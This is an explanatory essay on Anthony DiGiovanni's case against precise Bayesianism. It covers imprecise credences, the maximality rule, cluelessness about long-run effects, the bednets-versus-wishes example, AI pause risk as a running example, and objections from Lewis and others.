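# DiGiovanni's argument against precise Bayesianism and its consequences for longtermist choice

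## Single probabilities, sets of probabilities and cluelessness about the long run

Precise Bayesianism is the view that a rational person's degrees of belief form a single probability distribution, which gives every claim a single probability. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, mostly reason this way. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argued that rationality doesn't require this, and that a person may sometimes decline to rank two possibilities by likelihood. Much of the interest in the question comes from people who want to improve the far future, since their plans depend on claims for which a single probability is hard to defend.

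### Credence and expected value

DiGiovanni uses "credence", or degree of belief, to mean the weight a person gives a possibility because of how plausible it seems, and deliberately takes as an input to decisions. The odds at which someone would bet are often called credences too, but they don't fit this definition because a bet is already a decision. Nor do the probabilities an economist might infer from someone's choices, which are also often called credences. By Savage's theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution, but that distribution need not match anything the person believes.

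For a precise Bayesian, credences obey the ordinary laws of probability. Certainties get 1, impossibilities get 0, and if X and Y cannot both be true, the credence in "X or Y" is the sum of the two. Someone who learns E moves their credence in X to $p(X \mid E) = p(X \cap E)/p(E)$. Given such a distribution $p$, the expected value of an action A is

$$EV_p(A) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, v_A(\omega),$$

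where $\omega$ runs over the ways the world might be and $v_A(\omega)$ is how good the result of A would be in each. Suppose a grant does 100 units of good if some claim X is true and 100 units of harm if X is false. At a credence of 0.55 in X its expected value is 55 − 45 = 10. Doing nothing scores 0, so the person who maximises expected value makes the grant.

A precise Bayesian must also hold, of any two claims, that the first is more likely than the second, less likely, or equally likely, because of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. This is the completeness requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates how demanding it is by comparing a rise of more than four degrees in global mean temperature by 2080 with getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which has probability 0.75. Someone with a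 credence of 0.75001 in the warming must judge it more likely than the coin event, and someone with a credence of 0.7497 must judge it less likely.

Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, describes a detective who is sure that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 name Smith, who also owned the gun and has a record. But Jones left footprints at the scene and has no alibi, and a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. The detective has no idea who did it, and it seems sensible to refuse to say that Smith is more likely to be guilty, that Jones is, or that they are equally likely. The detective then learns that 69 witnesses named Smith, not 68. If the detective's credence in Smith's guilt had been exactly 0.5, the extra witness would have to raise it, just as slight evidence of bias would change the credence of anyone who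 had thought a coin fair. Schoenfield thinks the detective can reasonably stay undecided. If so, the detective never considered the two equally likely to be guilty, and no single number represents the original attitude. A precise Bayesian has to reply that the detective should now lean slightly towards Smith.

### Sets of probabilities

The usual formal model of the detective's state replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions, $P$, which philosophers call a representor. They often picture it as a committee in which every member has a full set of precise credences, and the person believes whatever the members agree on. So the person considers X at least as likely as Y if and only if $p(X) \ge p(Y)$ for every $p$ in $P$. If some members consider X more likely and others consider Y more likely, the comparison is indeterminate. The model gives up completeness but keeps most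 of the rest of Bayesianism, since each member still obeys the probability laws and (on the standard account) updates in the ordinary way. When the 69th witness appears, every member raises its probability for Smith a little, but some remain below one half.

An interval credence collects the values that the members of the set give to one claim. If an urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in unknown proportion, every member gives red a probability of 1/3. Anywhere from zero to sixty marbles could be blue, so the members' values for blue run from 0 to 2/3, and the person's credence in blue is the interval [0, 2/3]. Yellow gets the same interval. Each member's values for blue and yellow add up to 2/3, but this can't be recovered from the two intervals, so they only summarize the actual model, which is the set.

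The idea is much older than effective altruism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief, John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared, and Isaac Levi defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s on. The philosopher James Joyce later argued that imprecise credences are the right response to unspecific evidence. Schoenfield makes the milder claim that evidence always supports a precise credence, but people with limited minds need not have one. In 2017, Richard Bradley developed a decision theory that allows imprecise credences.

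A decision theory is needed because expected value presupposes one distribution. Give the donor above a credence of [0.4, 0.7] in X, and the grant's expected value is anything from −20 to +40, against 0 for doing nothing. DiGiovanni's starting point for such cases is the maximality rule. It tells a person to strictly prefer A to B if and only if

$$EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } P.$$

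An action is permissible as long as no alternative beats it under every distribution in the set. Here the grant and doing nothing are both permissible, and they are incomparable rather than tied. If they were tied, any improvement to the grant would make the donor prefer it. But if the good the grant might do rises from 100 to 105, its lowest expected value is still negative, at −18, so the donor still has no preference.

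### Simple and complex cluelessness

This matters in practice because credences about important decisions are often not sharp. An action's consequences continue indefinitely, which is a particular problem for longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future should weigh most heavily when people choose how to do good. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes the worry that unforeseeable consequences are unlikely to cancel out and are probably larger than the ones people can assess. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean the resulting inability to say whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's.

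Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes two versions of the problem and thinks only one of them is serious. Her example of simple cluelessness is helping an old lady across the road. Stopping to help delays the helper, who then delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child. Everything that child goes on to do is then a consequence of helping. Such effects don't fade with time, and they don't cancel out either, because if many independent effects push up or down at random, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of their number. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady leads to a better history than walking past.

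The expected values of helping her and walking past can still be compared. For any story in which helping her leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a precisely parallel story in which walking past does, and we have no reason to think either more likely. If we give the two stories equal credence, they contribute exactly zero to the difference in expected value, which leaves the foreseeable benefit of getting her across. This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when the evidence is symmetric between them. The principle produces contradictions if applied without restriction. For example, a book of unknown colour has probability 1/2 of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower probability if the options are a long list of colours. Greaves accepts that nobody has yet formulated the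 right restriction, but she thinks some restricted version must be true because the statistics of medical trials rely on one.

Complex cluelessness arises when three conditions hold for a pair of actions A and B:

- there are some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable effects would systematically tend to be substantially better than B's;
- there are some reasons to think the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

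Greaves's main example of a case without such parallel stories is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly by counting the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. They leave out how those survivals affect the size of the population, and whether governments provide less health care once foreign donors are paying for it. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

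Greaves tentatively explores imprecise credences as a model of the predicament, but accepts that sceptics may be right that a rational person just settles on some credences and maximises expected value. She also points out that choosing a degree or deciding whether to give up caffeine meets the same three conditions, yet hardly anyone finds those choices deeply troubling. So either the altruist's discomfort is excessive or the three conditions don't fully capture its source.

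### Bednets and wishes

In *Maximal cluelessness*, a 2019 working paper published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2020, Andreas Mogensen applied the maximality rule to Greaves's bednets example. He chose what looks like the easiest comparison in philanthropy, between the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children at an average of about 7,500 dollars per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for just under 4,500 dollars, according to the estimate Mogensen took from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The philosopher Peter Singer had written that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen objected that this claim needs the qualification "all else being equal".

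The first complication is that it is unclear whether bednets raise or lower the population. More children survive, but parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer of them, and the studies Mogensen surveys reach different conclusions about whether the fall in births offsets the deaths averted. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. More people would put more strain on natural resources, reduce the number of wild animals and come up with more inventions, and there are serious arguments that extra lives worth living are good in themselves. Less malaria may also speed up economic growth, though the evidence is mixed.

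Changes in the environment and in the pace of technology presumably shift the risk of human extinction, by some minute amount in one direction or the other. Minute is enough. Mogensen cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom on which cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that exchange rate the future is worth at least $10^{16}$ lives, and a change of $10^{-16}$ in the chance of extinction matters as much as one child's life. Ignoring every long-run effect except extinction, the comparison comes down to

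$$EV_p(\text{bednets}) - EV_p(\text{wishes}) \approx s + V d_p,$$

where $s$ is the short-run advantage of the nets, $V$ is the value of the long-run future, and $d_p$ is how much more likely humanity is to survive, according to $p$, if the money goes to nets. With $V$ that large, $s$ hardly counts unless someone can show that $d_p$ is zero to about sixteen decimal places.

Mogensen thinks the evidence determines no such thing. A reasonable person's representor will then contain some distributions on which bednets have the higher expected value and others on which wishes do. Maximality therefore permits either donation. The impartial donor prefers neither the Against Malaria Foundation nor Make-A-Wish, but is not indifferent between them.

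The argument has least support on how wide the representor should be, and Mogensen admits that he cannot prove this step and is appealing largely to intuition. Joyce found a counterexample to one tempting rule, that a credence should span every objective chance the evidence leaves open. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards its grey side has a partner equally biased towards its black side. The coin's bias could be anything, yet the credence that it lands grey side up should be exactly 1/2. No replacement rule is generally accepted, so there is no agreed way to decide how wide the representor should be when the evidence is unclear.

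Mogensen concludes only that nobody can rule out maximality, and that people should avoid conclusions that conflict with it. Rival rules also have faults. One of them, which ranks actions by their lowest expected value across the set of probabilities, requires extreme pessimism. Some philosophers have taken the verdict on the two charities as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs altogether.

### The 2025 post

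Mogensen's argument depends on the claim that imprecise credences can be rational, which DiGiovanni set out to defend. The post appeared in January 2025 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites whose readers are mostly used to giving a best guess and acting on it. DiGiovanni was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering in the future. The post draws heavily on DiGiovanni's earlier writing with Jesse Clifton, who also wrote nearly all of the appendix on whether even an ideal reasoner would have precise credences. DiGiovanni did not list Clifton as an author because Clifton had not reviewed that version in detail.

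DiGiovanni defends two claims: that the general arguments for always having determinate beliefs are unconvincing, and that indeterminate beliefs call for a different way of making decisions. If both are right, there is a workable alternative to acting on one's best guess. DiGiovanni does not argue in the post that beliefs about the far future, or any other practical question, should be severely indeterminate, and is not confident of this even for the post's main example, whether working to pause AI development makes a global catastrophe less likely. The two claims do not by themselves imply large changes in which causes to support, though in DiGiovanni's experience people who accept them are much more inclined to find the case for cluelessness compelling. DiGiovanni made that case separately, in a June 2025 sequence of posts about unawareness, which means not having thought of some of an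 action's possible consequences.

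## DiGiovanni's case for leaving some likelihoods undecided

### Beliefs, and why results don't settle them

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni asks what form a person's beliefs should take. He sets aside betting odds, the probabilities that economists infer from choices, and the credences of an ideal reasoner. Even if a mind with unlimited computing power ought to have a probability for everything, that wouldn't tell the rest of us what our credences should be. He also sets aside how to report a belief. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 40% likely, but isn't confident in the figure, might wonder whether to tell people "40%" or "35% to 45%". DiGiovanni asks whether the belief itself should be more like the number or the range.

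Some people don't separate beliefs from decisions in this way. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has written that his preferred way of reasoning often lets him reach a decision without settling his beliefs about anything else. DiGiovanni answers that such a person might still, on reflection, accept preferences that leave some options unranked.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) considered several meanings of "good results" and thought that judging beliefs by the results of the decisions they inform doesn't narrow the choice of beliefs much under any of them. The best-known arguments for Bayesianism are Dutch book arguments, which try to show that anyone who breaks the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose money. But to avoid a certain loss, a person only has to behave as if they had some prior (a set of credences held before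 the evidence comes in) and some utility function. It needn't be any particular prior, and the person needn't calculate with it. Someone with a set of probability distributions can also avoid certain losses by following a suitable rule for choosing between plans.

Track records don't settle the matter either. A method that worked before deserves trust only if whatever made it work is still operating. Gut feelings are a decent guide to people's characters and a poor guide to stocks, and psychology gives us a rough idea why. That explanation needs its own justification, and if the justification is always another track record, the chain of justifications never ends. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that longtermists have also never observed whether any of their decisions made the whole future better. Some mistakes about the future are permanent too, so nobody can try one strategy after another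 and keep the best.

People often claim that precise credences lead to better decisions, but DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question. If a grant helps when X is true and does equal harm when X is false, making it is a good decision judged by a 0.55 credence in X but a bad one judged by a 0.45 credence. Testing beliefs on practice problems doesn't solve this, since someone still has to decide which practice problems resemble the real ones.

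So Clifton and DiGiovanni think the choice has to rest on principles people accept for other reasons, such as fit with the evidence or Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The two writers favour suspending judgment where those principles don't fix a belief. If results can't show that precise beliefs are better, that removes one argument for precision. But it doesn't give a reason to be imprecise, because results then can't show that precise beliefs are worse either.

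### The AI pause

DiGiovanni's main example, which Nicolas Macé wrote for the post, is about someone who wants to know whether working on a pause in AI development would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A pause could let safety research catch up with the technology and give governments time to prepare. It could be necessary if alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is hard enough. But a pause could come while the leading models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for research on them to help much. Computing power and better algorithms might also accumulate during the pause, and it might be mainly the cautious developers who obey it.

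The person thinks about this for a long time, compares it with past cases and gives some weight to what well-informed people believe. They still can't say whether a pause is more likely to lower the risk or raise it, and the two don't seem equally likely either. If pressed, they would say "lower", but the answer feels arbitrary to them.

Clifton suggested similar cases. Publishing tests of AI ability may help companies improve their models more than it helps policymakers. Research that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general may still raise the risk if alignment mostly lacks time for steps that must be done in sequence.

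DiGiovanni argues, roughly, that a credence needs a reason, either from the evidence or from a general principle. In the pause example, these rule out some ways of weighing the considerations but leave several open. One might give 0.45 and another 0.65. Settling on 0.55 would favour one weighting over the others for no reason, or for a reason outweighed by the case for suspending judgment.

A Bayesian will answer that priors exist for this situation. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias can spread their credence over the possible biases and arrive at 1/2 for heads. That works because heads and tails are symmetrical. The arguments about a pause lack this symmetry, so someone weighing them can't set a credence the same way. The dispute is then over whether, for every question, some single prior fits a person's state of knowledge better than any other. The pause makes this hard to believe,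 but one hard case doesn't refute it, and DiGiovanni describes the arbitrariness only as a "prima facie motivation".

Precise Bayesians can be very uncertain without suspending judgment, though the two are easily confused. Someone can have very wide error bars on how much a pause would change the risk and still have a definite average. Someone unsure which of two models to trust can put 60% on a model that gives X a probability of 0.3 and 40% on one that gives 0.8, for an overall probability of exactly 0.5. And someone who expects further reading to change their credence greatly, in an unknown direction, still has a credence today, equal to the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, describes himself as this sort of Bayesian and often expects his credences to "vary wildly over time". All of these people can say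 whether they currently think X is more likely than not, whereas someone who suspends judgment in DiGiovanni's sense can't, and may expect that no amount of further thought will change this.

He also separates his view from infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory for reasoners in a world too complex for them to model. David Manheim objected in a comment on the post that nearly every environment is more complex than we are, so the criticism of precise credences already applies almost everywhere. DiGiovanni agreed that it is pervasive but thought it gives little guidance on when conflicting considerations should leave a person undecided, the question that matters for the pause.

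### Why slightly more evidence changes nothing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that working on a pause has the same payoffs as the donor's grant, +100 if the pause helps and −100 if it backfires. Suppose also that the person's credence in X, the claim that the pause helps, is again [0.4, 0.7]. If X has probability $q$, the expected value of working on a pause is $200q - 100$, which ranges from −20 to +40 as before. Under maximality, neither working on a pause nor doing nothing ranks above the other.

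Now some weak evidence $E$ arrives that is 1.1 times as probable if the pause helps as if it backfires. On the standard rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, each distribution in the set updates separately by conditioning on $E$. If all of them agree on the 1.1, each multiplies its odds by that figure:

$$\frac{p(X \mid E)}{p(\text{not-}X \mid E)} = 1.1 \times \frac{p(X)}{p(\text{not-}X)}.$$

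A person who started at exactly 0.5 makes the same update, but with a different result.

| Strength of evidence | Precise credence | Its EV | Interval credence | Its EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 to 0.70 | −20 to +40 |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | +5 | 0.42 to 0.72 | −15 to +44 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | +20 | 0.50 to 0.78 | 0 to +56 |

The precise person was indifferent and now favours acting. The other person's interval has also moved, but its lowest expected value is still negative, so the choice remains open. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the lower end of the interval to one half, and the choice favours the pause at any higher ratio. Deciding against the pause would take stronger evidence, about 2.3 times as probable if the pause backfires as if it doesn't, because 0.7 is further from one half than 0.4 is.

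DiGiovanni's own example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. Suppose someone takes the letter's nearly 34,000 signatures as a small point in favour of a pause but remains undecided overall. If the number then rises to 40,000, the evidence that a pause would help is slightly better, but DiGiovanni thinks such a small improvement would still leave the person with no clue. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and Schoenfield's example of the detective and the extra eyewitness shows the same pattern. DiGiovanni adds that the person would presumably also have had no clue if they had known about all 40,000 signatures from the start, and that learning of some of them later shouldn't make a difference.

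This is a good argument against saying that the person thought the two outcomes exactly equally likely. It is weaker against a precise Bayesian who says that the person has an exact credence somewhere near one half but hasn't worked out what it is. That person wouldn't change their mind over 6,000 signatures either, since they wouldn't know which side of one half their credence was on before or after. They would respond to the letter in the same way whether or not they had an exact credence. To show that they don't have one, DiGiovanni has to go back to the argument from arbitrariness.

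Small pieces of evidence still accumulate. In the invented example, four independent pieces of strength 1.1 leave the choice open, and a fifth settles it.

### Are the endpoints any less arbitrary?

It takes five pieces only because the interval began at 0.4, and would have taken six if the interval had begun at 0.38. DiGiovanni himself raises the problem of choosing endpoints. If it is arbitrary to settle on one number, settling on two hardly seems better. For the pause, he can't say why the interval should be 0.45 to 0.65 rather than 0.42 to 0.66 or 0.5 to 0.7.

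DiGiovanni answers that the beliefs themselves are vague. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but some piles clearly are heaps and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a person's evidence might clearly allow a credence of 0.55 and clearly rule out 0.05, while 0.42 is a borderline case. DiGiovanni suspects that no formal model can capture a vague standard perfectly. But people still need something definite to use in a decision rule, so he offers the set of distributions as a less bad approximation than a single distribution. He argues that having to make some choices arbitrarily doesn't justify making all of them arbitrarily.

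That is a fair reply when the verdict doesn't depend on the exact endpoints of the range, but sometimes it does. With a range of 0.45 to 0.65, the pause stays unranked, while with 0.5 to 0.7, the slightest further evidence in its favour would settle the question. For someone between the two, it is vague whether they should suspend judgment. DiGiovanni accepts that the cutoff is vague for humans, but says it is no more arbitrary than the point at which a precise Bayesian's credence passes one half.

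A reader pressed the objection in the comments, asking how much justification a credence needs before it belongs in the set. Nobody can prove without circularity that the future will resemble the past, and this problem of induction seems to leave some arbitrariness in every credence. DiGiovanni replied by distinguishing two kinds of arbitrariness. Formalization arbitrariness comes from putting a vague belief into exact terms, such as writing 0.45 when 0.44 would have done as well. Epistemic arbitrariness comes from going beyond the principles one accepts when forming the belief itself. He thinks an interval involves only formalization arbitrariness, whereas a single number for the pause involves both. He adds that the problem of induction doesn't force anyone into epistemic arbitrariness, because Occam's razor counts against the idea that whatever makes the sun rise will suddenly change tomorrow.

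The reader thought the problem recurs. Applying Occam's razor to the sunrise relies on intuition, and so does weighing the arguments about a pause. Both questions partly resemble cases where the reader's intuitions have worked before. The intuitions about the pause are much weaker, but that is a difference of degree. The reader therefore asked what non-arbitrary standard would justify trusting the strong intuition while letting suspension of judgment override the weak one.

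DiGiovanni grants that he has no complete theory to settle this, and that the weights people give to different principles will be fuzzy. He finds it most compelling that intervals should be narrow where the evidence is weighty and wide where it isn't, but he doesn't claim that this is objective. He distinguishes intuitions about basic principles of reasoning, which have nothing deeper to rest on, from intuitions about the far future, which are worth trusting only if there is some reason to think they track the facts.

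This argument doesn't supply a standard for deciding which intuitions to trust. But a precise Bayesian needs one too, since choosing 0.55 means deciding which intuitions to trust and then how to combine them into one number. DiGiovanni can therefore claim little more than that a range is less arbitrary than a number. Someone who trusts their weak intuitions more than he does could accept the whole argument and still end up with a range narrow enough that they can act.

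The reader would have preferred to treat the question as one of ethics, where people may care less about maximising expected value when the answer depends on shaky credences. Some arbitrariness in what one cares about is easier to accept. DiGiovanni hesitated because he objects to any decision rule that relies on such credences.

### A forecast with eight decimals

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend how likely it is to rain tomorrow and getting the answer "0.50496847". Most people would find that many digits arbitrary and silly. Clifton then imagines the friend defending the digits with arguments that people use against imprecise credences, such as that leaving them out would throw away information, or that people who guess more decimals do better on average. Clifton reasons that if these arguments don't persuade anyone to keep eight decimals,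 they can't show that imprecision is always irrational, and the remaining question is how imprecise to be in each case.

Two commenters defended precision. One said that precise credences are a standard for ideal reasoners, which humans should approximate as well as they can. Bayesians already know that humans also can't hold a probability for every hypothesis and update all of them instantly. The other pointed out that 0.5 is as much a single number as 0.50496847 and almost exactly as accurate. On this account, the long answer sounds silly because its digits suggest that hardly anything could change the friend's mind. "0.5" might be the average of a distribution whose middle half lies between 0.4 and 0.6, while the long answer suggests one whose middle half lies between 0.50496846 and 0.50496848.

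The second reply explains the silliness without giving up precise credences, so the silliness on its own proves little. Clifton's case is stronger as a question about justification. Even if a decision depended on the eighth decimal, having to decide wouldn't give the friend a reason to put a 7 there rather than a 6. This shows that some imprecision is reasonable, but not that a lot of it is. Clifton suggests that a rain forecast shouldn't be more precise than about one part in a thousand, and a range that narrow would rarely stop anyone from deciding whether to take an umbrella. Justifying a range as wide as 0.4 to 0.7 requires an argument about the particular question.

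### Would an ideal reasoner have precise credences?

The appeal to ideal reasoners assumes that they would have a single probability for everything. Clifton questions this in the appendix to DiGiovanni's post. He imagines a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of its beliefs and can compute any expected value at once. He then starts from comparisons of the form "A is more likely than B" and lists some conditions that these might satisfy:

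- **Transitivity:** if A is more likely than B, and B than C, then A is more likely than C.
- **Completeness:** any A and B can be compared, as precise Bayesianism requires.
- **Boundedness:** nothing is less likely than an impossibility or more likely than a certainty.
- **Separability:** if A can't be true together with B or with C, then "A or B" is likelier than "A or C" exactly when B is likelier than C.

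If the comparisons also meet a technical continuity condition, exactly one probability distribution matches them. Richard Bradley showed in 2017 that without completeness, a set of distributions matches the comparisons, as long as the reasoner could fill in the missing ones consistently and a further technical condition holds. So whether an ideal reasoner must be precise depends on whether it must be able to compare everything. Clifton looks for a principle that would give such a reasoner a single prior.

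The principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities, gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are described. Bas van Fraassen illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1, about which nothing else is known. Spreading credence evenly over the possible lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is no longer than 1/2. Spreading it evenly over the possible areas of a face gives 1/4, because a side of 1/2 makes a face of area 1/4. Using volume gives 1/8, and in general using the $k$th power of the length gives $(1/2)^k$. Nothing in the example favours one description over the others. Averaging the answers doesn't help, since there are infinitely many powers and no way to spread credence evenly over all of them. Clifton considers applying the principle only to whatever explains everything else in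 the world, such as the initial state of the fundamental particles. He allows that this might work for initial states, but asks how anyone would spread credence evenly over the possible laws of nature.

Occam's razor has a similar problem, because theories aren't always comparable in simplicity. It is hard to say whether a physics with 25 kinds of particle and three forces is simpler than one with 17 kinds and four forces. Clifton finds it natural to imagine a superintelligent judge who ranks some theories by simplicity and leaves other comparisons undecided.

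Solomonoff induction is an attempt to turn simplicity into a number. It treats each hypothesis as a program $a$ that prints out a sequence of observations, and gives it a prior weight proportional to

$$2^{-K(a)},$$

where $K(a)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of its shortest description. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. But the length depends on the programming language. For any finite set of observations, Clifton argues, someone could find a peculiar language in which a very short program prints all of them and then makes absurd predictions. In such a language, the hypothesis that all emeralds will turn blue tomorrow could be simpler than the hypothesis that they will stay green.

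Manheim thought this was wrong in practice, though he was "far less confident" about it than about his other objection. Solomonoff induction requires people to choose the language before they see any data, so they can't tailor it to fit. A peculiar language also takes a long program to describe in any other language, and he expected that program to be similarly long whichever language one starts from. DiGiovanni replied that he would have to think about it more.

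Choosing the language in advance prevents tailoring, but it doesn't determine which language to choose. Measuring how peculiar a language is by translating it into another one requires choosing that second language too. Mathematicians have proved that switching between general-purpose languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as data accumulate. But with finite data, that amount can be large enough to change the predictions. Even if Manheim's penalty removed every peculiar language, many natural-looking ones would remain, each with a slightly different prior. Clifton thinks a reasoner with no grounds for choosing among them could reasonably keep them all. He concludes only that the principles we would accept on reflection may well not single out one prior.

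## The case for acting on a best guess, and the replies

Most defenders of precision start from the fact that people have to act even if no principle singles out one prior. They argue that nobody can avoid having a best guess, or that people who refuse to use theirs do worse.

### Every decision as a bet

Nate Soares grants that humans can't produce precise credences and that their intuitions shift with the framing of a question. He thinks they need a number anyway, because "every decision in life involves a 'bet' of sorts", including the decision to wait for more information. On this view, someone who goes to work on an AI pause has bet that it will help, and so has a credence above one half in that claim, even if they say they are suspending judgment.

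An observer can't infer a precise credence from a single choice. Someone might work on a pause because they promised a colleague they would, whatever their credence. To infer a number, the observer needs a whole pattern of choices that satisfies Savage's axioms, one of which requires the person to rank every pair of options. Someone who suspends judgment denies that they have to do this, so the inference assumes the point in dispute.

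In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni replies that judging an option's total consequences is different from judging what is best to do overall. People can use total consequences to narrow their options as far as they have reason to, and then choose on other grounds. For example, many moral views include a duty to address ongoing atrocities, which DiGiovanni thinks favours work against factory farming. People could also think harder about what good decisions would look like. He quotes a writer who imagines sitting at a poker table without knowing the rules, or what a card game is. Most people in that seat would ask how the game works rather than assign credences to their muddled picture of it and make the bet with the highest expected value.

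This is a good answer for anyone who has other grounds for choosing. A pure impartial altruist, who values only total consequences, has no other grounds and may as well pick at random from the options maximality permits. Soares could fairly ask what is wrong with picking the best guess. It is permissible, but the altruist has no reason to prefer it to the other permitted options. Some people defend acting on the best guess as a wager, arguing that you lose nothing by it if judgment should be suspended and gain if it shouldn't. That works for the pure altruist, but everyone else would lose the chance to act on their other values.

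### Averaging the committee

If a representor is like a committee, an obvious remedy for deadlock is to let the members vote. Lewis complains that maximality is "radically anti-majoritarian", since one dissenting member can block a comparison. He would accept this if a person had no idea which members were more plausible than others, but he thinks people nearly always have some idea. He can allow that the chance of rain tomorrow might be 0.05 or 0.7 and still find one of those figures more reasonable. If each member $p_i$ gets a weight $w_i$ for its plausibility, and the weights add up to 1, the set collapses into one distribution:

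$$\bar p(X) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(X).$$

DiGiovanni answers that the weights are usually as indeterminate as the credences. Each member of the set already stands for one way of weighing the arguments about, say, a pause, and the person couldn't tell which way was best. Their intuitions about the weights will conflict too. If they would still name particular weights if forced to choose, that makes those weights better than other exact weights, but it doesn't make them better than no exact weights. We also can't assume that such intuitions always lean towards the truth. DiGiovanni cites Philip Tetlock's finding that undergraduates forecast worse than chance, and studies of overconfidence among people predicting the stock market.

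Giving every member equal weight avoids the appeal to intuition, but the result depends on how the interval is expressed, as in the cube factory problem. In an invented example, the probability that a pause helps lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Spreading weight evenly over the probabilities gives an average probability of 0.50. Spreading it evenly over the odds in favour gives 0.56, and over the odds against, 0.44. With payoffs of +100 and −100, the pause is then worth 0, +11 or −11 respectively.

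Lewis has two further complaints about sets that are harder to dismiss. First, people can barely tell which distributions belong in their own representor, yet adding a single extreme member can change the verdict under maximality, though it would hardly move a weighted average. The second complaint is belief inertia. Suppose someone's credences about a coin of unknown bias range from 0 to 1. However often they flip it, the range stays the same, because the set always contains a member too extreme for the flips to shift much. For example, a member whose prior is equivalent to one head and 9,999 tails will still put the chance of heads below 1% after 80 heads in 100 flips. Lewis worries that a few milder versions of this member could keep someone undecided about bednets through any number of studies.

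An imprecise believer can exclude the stubborn members, and DiGiovanni thinks intervals should narrow as evidence accumulates. But excluding them requires the sort of plausibility judgment that Lewis says people have. If those judgments are good enough to trim the set, they can't be worthless for weighting the remaining members. So Lewis has a strong case against very wide sets. It doesn't follow that the trimming should continue until one distribution remains, because a person can be sure that one member is absurd and have no view on how two sensible ones compare.

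### The forecasting record

Lewis also cites his forecasting record. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any other EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew very little about the politics of the 27 countries involved, but he answered 10%, and none of them scheduled one. Across his forecasts, his Brier score (a measure of squared error, so lower is better) was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Always answering 50% would score 0.5. Lewis imagines a counterpart with a probability interval so wide that they couldn't say whether to take an even-money bet against a referendum. He thinks this person is too cautious and misses profitable bets.

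DiGiovanni points out that an interval isn't a number picked at random, so beating chance doesn't by itself show that precise forecasters beat imprecise ones. The argument needs evidence that people lose information when they make their forecasts less precise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) provide some in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions in a US government forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With three bins, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. The table gives the median increase in error for each group. The superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

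| Group | Median Brier score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

(Always answering 50% scores 0.25 here, because this version of the score is half of Lewis's.) The superforecasters' percentage increases in error look large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Rounding to seven bins raised their error by an average of 86% on forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, but by 2% on forecasts near 50%. In comments to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman likewise noted that precision helped most with very rare events. Education and numeracy hardly predicted who benefited from precision, but practice and an hour of training did.

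Friedman and colleagues also looked for the number of bins at which the loss stopped being statistically detectable. It averaged 6.1 per question and 11.3 per superforecaster. Finer distinctions might still carry information that the test was too weak to detect.

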